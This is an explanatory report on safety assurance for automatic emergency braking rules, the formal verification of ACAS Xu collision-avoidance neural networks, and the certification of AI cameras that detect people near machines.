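Nearly all new American cars have AEB. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would install it, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans. The promise required very little of the systems, but Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires much more.

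| | 2016 promise | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Test speeds with a vehicle ahead | 12 and 25 mph | Up to 62 mph |
| Result | Slow by 10 mph in one test, or by 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact, in daylight and darkness |
| Needless braking | No requirement | Two tests |

The system must also brake outside the range of the no-contact tests, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and up to 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). In the tests for needless braking, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and the system may add only slight braking.

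NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Claims Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024). The agency gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, two years longer than it had first proposed.

Carmakers still objected, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker filed petitions (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but refused the other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance sued in January 2025 and called the requirements "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025). Consumer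 Reports replied in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible.

The new administration began a review within days, and the court put the case on hold in February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars struggled to consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

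Perez quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group also found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a robotaxi can carry lidar and other sensors that would add a lot to the price of a family car. The potential deaths are a better argument against the delay. If NHTSA's estimate is right, two years of less capable cars could eventually lead to around 720 more deaths, though fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

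The industry's objection is reasonable at high speeds, where avoiding all contact requires early braking and so risks more needless braking. But this doesn't justify postponing every requirement. NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for daylight tests at moderate speeds and allow more time for the hardest tests. It should be more reluctant to relax the tests in darkness, where pedestrians most need the help.

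### What a fixed test can and cannot secure

FMVSS No. 127 sets fixed tests, which suit a function as narrow as AEB, whereas the UN regulations on automated driving rely on a safety case.

There is also evidence that performance in such tests is related to safety on the road. PARTS compared its crash data with the results of NHTSA's existing consumer tests. In one of these, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph and must brake without the driver's help. Models that failed had a smaller reduction in real crashes than AEB cars in general.

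But a fixed test covers only what its designers include. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) quotes a cycling organisation's complaint that the proposed rule did not test for cyclists, and the final version covers only vehicles ahead and pedestrians. A car could therefore pass every test and still fail to brake for a bicycle or a road worker in a reflective jacket. IIHS added a motorcycle and a semitrailer to its own test in 2024, and it can change its test much faster than a federal agency can amend a rule.

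Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard although nothing is in the way, is even harder to cover. It can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close, and it gives people a reason to turn AEB off. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints, and later widened it to about 3 million vehicles. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could trigger false warnings and sudden braking, a fault that a test of the car as originally sold would not have caught.

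The two false-braking tests in FMVSS No. 127 can rule out only gross errors. By the rule of three, a car that passes 20 runs over the steel plate could still brake needlessly on about one run in seven, and the result would not show how the car responds to shadows, bridges or bends. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need 300,000 miles of varied driving without a case. Thirty cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each, although a major software update would weaken the evidence. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking in its 2026 proposal. It could also require carmakers to report how often AEB activates in customers' cars and how often there was nothing to hit.

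## Proving properties of a neural network that keeps aircraft apart

Tests on a track and miles on the road cover only some of the situations that a system can meet, so they can miss a dangerous one. For a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that the output obeys a rule for every input in a region. The standard example is a set of 45 networks that researchers built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. In 2017, one proof about these networks took more than two days. The best programs now need less than two minutes, but what they prove is much weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide.

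### From a table of scores to 45 networks

All large airliners carry a system that warns of an impending collision. ACAS X is a newer family of these systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. It chooses one of five advisories once a second: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the system chooses an advisory. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory can lead to several next situations with known probabilities. Collisions count heavily against an advisory, and unnecessary alerts slightly. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to score every advisory in every situation. In flight, the system looks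 up the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score.

Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each of five advisories in 120 million combinations of these quantities, or 600 million scores in total. It originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed some entries where the scores change smoothly, but it still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers have room for roughly 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

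Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training, which minimises the squared error, preserved only 72% to 74% of the turning advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a small error reverses their order. Penalising errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better raised this to 90% to 94%. The network took up 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower than the table.

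To recover the speed, they divided the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, and only one network has to run in a given situation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had about 1,451 near-collisions and the table had 1,472, a difference that could well be due to chance. The networks also gave slightly fewer alerts than the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

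### Why every input is hard to cover

Suppose a network must never choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and straight ahead. Testing 100 values of each of the five inputs would take 10 billion runs and still miss the values in between, which a proof must also cover.

The structure of the networks makes this possible. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up weighted outputs from the layer before and applies a function called ReLU. If the sum is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the unit is called active. If the sum is negative, ReLU turns it into zero and the unit is inactive. Once the active units are known, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits.

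A network with two hidden units shows the problem on a small scale. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2. The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because it ignores that h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. Splitting the problem into cases by which units are active gives the exact maximum of y.

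| Active units | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2. The stricter rule that y never exceeds 1.9 is false. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample because it gives y = 2.

### Reluplex and the ten rules

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that avoids most of the splitting. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, and proves the rule if it can show that no such input exists.

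In the small example, Reluplex would look for an input that makes y at least 2.01. Since h₂ cannot be more than 2, h₁ must be at least 0.01, so the first unit is active. The second is active by the same reasoning. When both are active, y = 2x₁, which cannot reach 2.01, so Reluplex would complete the proof without any splits.

Larger networks do need some splits. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the value of each unit before and after ReLU as two variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after five repairs have not fixed it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often fixed all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Reluplex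 solved all eight of their simple test questions, each in at most 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose program they tried solved three within four hours.

They then checked ten rules on the ACAS Xu networks. In this version the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
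| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Refuted for 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
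| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network from rule 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

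The counterexample to rule 8 exposed a real fault: the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of rule 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That is plausible, but it means they revised the requirement after the system had failed it. In a real certification, someone other than the developer should approve such a change.

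Reluplex can also prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. At three of five test points, no change to the input within the tested range altered the advisory. At the other two, Reluplex found a change that did.

### Faster verifiers and the 2026 competition

Most of the leading programs now start with a cheaper calculation than simplex. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and carry these through the network. In the small example, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1 when z lies between −2 and 2. Therefore

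y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than the 4 that came from separate ranges, because x₂ now cancels out. It is still above 2, so the program splits on a unit and calculates again. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

Developers compare their programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The ten ACAS Xu rules are still one of the tests. This test has 186 questions, which include checking the first four rules on all 45 networks, and the organisers allow 116 seconds for each question.

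Three programs answered all 186 questions, including the five on which Reluplex ran out of time. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. Proving rule 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and now takes less than two minutes, which is at least 1,500 times faster, although better hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

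Verifiers can now prove properties of some large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules about an image classifier with 138 million weights, some about changes to a single pixel and others about changes to the whole image. None of the verifiers proved any of 45 claims that road-sign classifiers would withstand small changes in brightness. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of these claims, so most of the failures were due to the networks rather than the verifiers.

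### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, if a network adds 100 million to its input and then subtracts 100 million, exact arithmetic turns an input of 1 into an output of 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so the 1 is lost to rounding in the first step and the output is 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the output is 1, which is false for the program that runs. Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a much smaller error can push a result over a limit if it is already close.

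The verifier's calculations can go wrong in the same way. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

Rounding also caused trouble for the competition's referees. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a rule while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a program that proved the rule.

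Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. An aviation authority could reasonably ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers. It would be better if verifiers output each proof in a form that a small, simple program can check, and the organisers eventually want to make this compulsory. At least one entrant, PyRAT, already accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor, though not on faster graphics hardware.

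### From a single advisory to a whole flight

A proof covers only the rule as written. Rule 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second or more. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, they meet within 0.93 seconds. Even a strong turn begun at once would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The rule is a sensible check that the network does not stop alerting when a collision is imminent, but it hardly matters for avoiding the collision. A rule covering the half-minute before would be more useful.

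The advisory also depends on more than the output of one network. In the system that Julian and colleagues describe, the sensors are imperfect, so the software scores several possible positions of the intruder and combines the results. It then adjusts the scores, for example to stop a strong alert from ending too early. A rule that holds for the raw scores may not hold after these steps, and vice versa.

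Even a perfect advisory covers only one second of the flight, after which the aircraft have moved and the system chooses again. To verify the whole flight, an analyst would start with a set of possible positions and speeds, find every advisory that the networks could give, calculate where both aircraft might be a second later, and repeat. The sets tend to grow, because the analyst has to enclose complicated shapes in simpler ones. If this adds 5% to the width of a set each second, the set is almost 19 times as wide after a minute. When a set straddles the border between two advisories, the analyst has to follow both. The analyst also has to make an assumption about what the intruder will do.

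Katz and colleagues left this problem to future work. Some current verifiers, including CORA and NNV, can analyse a network together with the machine it controls, but most of the competition's problems concern single outputs.

An analyst can avoid following the flight step by step by looking for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling while the controller is at work, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy. Proving that it falls everywhere in a region shows that the machine settles down instead of veering off. The 2026 competition had 80 questions of this kind about a simplified drone, and two programs answered them all, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The test used another neural network to approximate how the drone moves, so the proofs are only as reliable as that approximation. Keeping clear of a second aircraft that moves unpredictably is a harder problem than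 settling down.

### Why nobody can write the rule for a runway

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. Its networks have five inputs with a clear physical meaning, and developers can compare the networks' outputs with the table's. If a network breaks a rule in some region of the inputs, the developers could keep the table for that region and use the network everywhere else.

A camera that looks for a runway produces many thousands of numbers, and engineers cannot specify a runway in terms of those numbers, just as they cannot specify a pedestrian. Researchers can still prove that the network's answer for a photograph labelled by a person stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. This rules out small adversarial changes altering the answer for that photograph, but it does not show that the network will recognise another runway in rain or at dusk.

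A competition test about taxiing aircraft avoids the problem by replacing the camera with a network that draws a picture of the taxiway. It draws the picture from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network steers using that picture. Together they form one network with four inputs, so rules are easy to state again. Nine programs answered all 60 questions. But the proofs apply only to pictures that the first network can draw. If it never draws a puddle or a parked van, the proofs don't show how the aircraft would steer when one appears in a real camera image.

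### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation software standards also start from written requirements, so authorities in Europe and the United States are developing additional rules and guidance for trained networks. Most of this work was unfinished in late 2026.

| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation agency's concept paper | Guidance for applicants | Issue 2 dates from March 2024; the agency published a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 |
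| EU aviation agency's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing and certifying products with machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| US roadmap | Principles and priorities | First version, from 2024 |

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 only processes information, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. A network that suggests a turn to a remote pilot would probably be level 1, and one that turns the aircraft itself would probably be level 2 or 3.

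EASA wants evidence that a system works reliably in its declared operating conditions, that its data are representative, and that it can handle unfamiliar inputs. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody checks its results fully and independently. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own, and the Tempe accident supports this.

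Proofs could supply part of this evidence. In 2023 EASA published a report on such proofs jointly with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Collins also contributed a test to the competition, using networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. In 2026, seven programs answered all 62 questions about these networks. The evidence for a camera system has to come mainly from data and testing.

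The November 2025 proposal would give aviation its own version of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal is meant to add them to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that this second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA did not include it in the list of recent work it gave the conference in September.

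The industry standard is also behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025 they told a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists publication for the end of December. The supporting material is due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The first edition will therefore probably not cover such systems fully.

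For ACAS Xu, the wait does little harm, since the table can do the same job on a computer with enough memory. The wait matters more for functions that have no conventional version, such as finding a runway with a camera. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* mentions image processing among the uses that interest manufacturers.

The FAA's roadmap is a strategy rather than a set of requirements. AIN's *FAA issues first artificial intelligence roadmap* (2024) describes a 31-page document prepared in consultation with industry and other regulators, including EASA. The roadmap sets out seven guiding principles, including working within existing aviation processes as far as possible. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the FAA acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. A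 US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), examined existing verification methods for uses including collision avoidance, and still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

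## AI that detects people near dangerous machines

A robot arm, a press or a reversing forklift can injure anyone who comes too close, so factories need a safety function that stops the machine in time. Light curtains have done this job for decades. A camera with a trained neural network can do it too, and unlike an ordinary light curtain, it can tell a worker from a pallet. But engineers can't specify in pixels what a person looks like. A Czech company nevertheless announced in 2025 that its AI camera had been certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. It is much less clear whether such cameras reduce injuries.

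### How a light curtain reaches its level

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts. When an arm blocks a beam, the receiver switches off its output and the machine stops. A power cut, a broken cable or a dead emitter also interrupts the signal, so most faults stop the machine. The dangerous faults leave the output stuck on, so designers add a second channel and make the device test itself while it runs.

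Suppose one channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the self-tests catch 99% of these failures in time. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then

10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

and the second channel lowers it further. The certificate for a safety radar made by Leuze, which also doesn't have to recognise people, gives a rate of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous failure in 64 million hours. This rate alone would fit SIL 3, but the radar has only SIL 2, because the level also depends on the design and on how the developers worked.

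The same calculation works for a camera's lens, cables and processor, but it leaves out the case where every component works and the network still misses someone. Self-tests for broken parts would not detect this failure. The light curtain also has a simple specification, which is to stop the machine when anything wider than the gap between two beams enters. The camera has a collection of training images in place of such a specification.

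### What a small miss rate adds up to

Suppose people approach a robot 200 times a day on 250 days a year, or 50,000 times a year. If the camera misses one approach in 1,000, it misses 50 a year. Most of these misses will not injure anybody, because the person steps back or the arm is elsewhere. But a SIL limits how often the safety function fails, whether or not someone gets hurt. If the robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, the camera fails 50 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0125 times an hour, which is 1,250 times the most that SIL 1 allows.

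To meet SIL 1, the camera would have to miss no more than one approach in 1.25 million. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 3.75 million approaches without a miss, or 75 years at this site. A manufacturer with 75 similar sites could record that many in one year, if it left the software unchanged.

A second camera may be a simple way to make detection more reliable. The machine stops if either camera detects a person, so the function fails only if both miss them. The benefit depends on how often the two cameras miss the same people.

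| Arrangement, each camera missing 1 in 1,000 | Approaches missed by the system | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Two, with independent misses | 1 in 1 million | 0.05 |
| Two, with 5% of misses shared | About 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Two, with 50% of misses shared | About 1 in 2,000 | 25 |
| Two that always miss the same people | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

Even if the two cameras failed independently, they would fall just short of SIL 1. The 5% in the table is the Leuze certificate's allowance for hardware failures with a shared cause. Two networks trained on similar photographs probably share far more than 5% of their misses. The second camera also adds false alarms, and workers may switch off a system that keeps stopping production needlessly.

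Assuming that misses are independent can also make a single camera look much better than it is. Someone who walks through the monitored zone in two seconds appears in 20 frames at ten frames a second. If misses were independent, a network that failed to detect people in half of all frames would miss only about one person in a million in all 20. But the person wears the same coat throughout, so a network that misses them in the first frame is likely to miss them in many of the others. Buyers should therefore ask for the miss rate per approach rather than per frame.

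ISO/IEC recommend making redundant models as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor. Using a different type of sensor is probably the most useful of these, because the colour of a person's coat does not affect radar, for example.

### IEC 61508 on artificial intelligence

The general functional safety standard contains very little about AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) cites a table in the standard that marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They interpret this as a warning about control systems that change themselves after a fault and so become unpredictable. A detector with fixed weights does not change itself after a fault.

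This reading is narrower than Lundteigen's, which is that the standard does not permit AI in safety functions at all. The narrower reading fits the wording of the table better, and it would help explain how an AI camera could get a certificate at SIL 1. But even if the standard does not ban AI outright, that does not give assessors a method for evaluating it. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. According to *AI at work* (2021), an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI merely referred developers to classic measures, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions.

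Braband and Schäbe propose treating the model's errors as random dangerous failures and reserving part of the permitted failure rate for them. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If the camera's hardware accounts for a tenth of that, nine tenths remain for the model's failures to detect people. At the hypothetical site, the model could then miss a person on about one in 1.4 million approaches.

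This usefully counts the misses, but they are random only in that nobody knows who will walk past next. Suppose the network almost never misses people in ordinary clothes but misses one in 50 people in rain capes. If 1% of approaches involve a cape, the site has ten misses a year, while an indoor site without capes has almost none. A single failure rate for the product would be wrong for both sites, so the certificate would have to specify the conditions in which the rate holds. Braband and Schäbe recognise this problem. They require training data that represent the place of use and suggest that the safety rules may have to restrict where the system operates.

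### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, provides a way to sort these cases, starting with what the AI does. The examples below are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A camera that stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A model that looks for signs of wear in the light curtain |
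| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A program that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A camera that slows the robot before anyone reaches the light curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A camera that counts finished parts |

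The second question is whether engineers know how to check the technology. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify methods for the rest. In class III, no known set of methods is enough. One product can contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

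At level D, existing safety methods suffice for any class, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At all other levels, the AI may learn only during development, class II needs additional evidence, and class III has no accepted solution. A person detector that stops a robot is at level A1, so assessors must decide whether its network belongs in class II or class III. The report gives no numerical test for this, and two competent assessors could disagree.

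The levels correspond roughly to the three arrangements that ISO/IEC distinguishes. In one, AI is part of the safety function, as with the camera that stops the machine. In another, AI controls the equipment and the safety function is separate. For example, a neural network might plan a robot's movements while a light curtain can cut the power regardless of what the network does. In the third, AI helps to design the safety function, which needs checking like any other design.

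A conventional safety function is by far the easiest way to justify guarding AI-controlled equipment, but some places have no good conventional safeguard. A light curtain cannot travel around a building site with an excavator, and a simple distance sensor would stop the excavator for every heap of soil. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion piece, therefore takes a position that is too strict as a general rule.

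ISO/IEC describe three designs that limit the damage when a model fails. A monitor can switch to a simpler backup, such as cutting the power, when the input looks unlike the training data. An ordinary program can restrict the model to safe actions, or several models can vote. Each has a weakness. For example, classifiers are often confidently wrong, so a monitor that relies on their confidence may not react. A tight limit can make the AI pointless. If an ordinary program stops the robot whenever anything comes within two metres, the AI camera can't keep it running when the object is only a pallet.

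*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The AI estimates the size of a hydrogen leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional system shuts everything down once the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn. The researchers put the AI at level D because it cannot block the shutdown.

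Level C seems more accurate, because the forecast is meant to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and ISO/IEC give a change in the demands on a safety system as an example of level C. The choice matters because level D requires no additional evidence about the AI. The separation is still valuable because the conventional system shuts the operation down even if the forecast is wrong and the operators wait.

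### The TS 22440 series

TR 5469 is guidance, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it as it can with a standard. A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to change this. Part 1 will contain requirements. Developers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and part 3 examples. According to the British standards body BSI, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series in a joint working group, and part 3 also covers how security threats can affect safety.

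None of this was final in autumn 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development. The requirements will be most useful if they specify what evidence is needed to place a network in class II. Each manufacturer has to produce that evidence through its own tests.

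### What the certificates cover

NeuraSafe is a camera certified to SIL 1. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world. When it detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or sound an alarm. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reports that TÜV certified the camera and that it can slow a robot when someone enters an orange zone and stop it when they enter a red one. Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier model, NeuraSmart, which it now offers as a cheaper, complementary system.

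Invanta's announcement gives the standard, EN 61508, and the level, SIL 1, but no miss rate, no description of the tests and no information about the lighting or clothing the camera can handle. If the SIL 1 limit covers missed people as well as broken parts, the camera would have to miss fewer than one approach in 1.25 million at the invented site, which would be remarkable for a trained detector. If the limit covers only hardware and the development process, the certificate is much weaker evidence that the camera will protect someone standing next to the press. A buyer should ask whether the limit covers missed people before removing a fence.

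The German accident insurers' *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (DGUV Test, 2026) apply to cameras that warn drivers of machines such as excavators about people nearby. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. In at least ten more positions, an obstacle hides about a third of the body. The camera must detect the person every time and must never mistake a cylinder in high-visibility colours for a person.

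The tests are right to include kneeling and vests, because IIHS found that some cars braked less reliably for pedestrians wearing reflective strips. But testing each required posture in both sets of clothing takes only 86 trials without an obstacle. By the rule of three, a perfect result shows only that the miss rate is below about one in 29, so a camera that passes could still miss more than 1,700 of 50,000 approaches.

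The machine also stands still during the test, which doesn't cover heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, all common on building sites. The camera may take up to 0.3 seconds to detect someone. A machine reversing at 10 km/h covers 0.8 metres in that time, and another 2.8 metres if the driver needs a second to react. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* announced that its camera had passed in March 2025, under an earlier version of the principles. Passing the test is useful evidence for a driver's aid, but it does not establish a SIL.

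Several other certified products protect people without having to recognise them.

| Product | What it senses | Certified level |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe | People in camera images, with AI | SIL 1 |
| LUIS EDGE AI | People in camera images, with AI | Passed a detection test; no SIL |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Distance, from the travel time of light | SIL 1 |
| Sonair ADAR | Distance, from ultrasound | SIL 2 |
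| Leuze radar | Objects, from radar echoes | SIL 2 |

The entries for the distance sensors come from SICK and from exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026). Advertising can blur the difference between these sensors and AI detectors, especially when a distance sensor guards a robot that AI controls. The sensor's certificate is then no evidence about the AI. "Certifiable" also means less than "certified". LUIS Technology's *Safe Vision AI* describes a camera with a "certifiable architecture", in which a separate safety controller monitors the AI, but does not cite a certificate.

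The research institute Fraunhofer IKS, which is itself developing an AI person detector, writes that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings. NeuraSafe appears to be an exception, but only at the lowest level. A press that can crush a hand may well need SIL 2 or SIL 3, in which case the designer should keep the light curtain and add the AI camera to it.

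### Whether fewer people get hurt

An added detection system can still prevent injuries, but showing that it does requires counting them. Controlled studies that count injuries seem to be scarce for industrial AI, and none seems to match the PARTS study of automatic braking.

Marketing claims are easier to find. Sentics sells *Safety Manager*, a camera system that records near misses and suggests improvements, and promises "a measurable increase in safety of up to 50%" within a few weeks. The claim comes with no study design, control group or definition of safety, and "up to" suggests the best result rather than the typical one.

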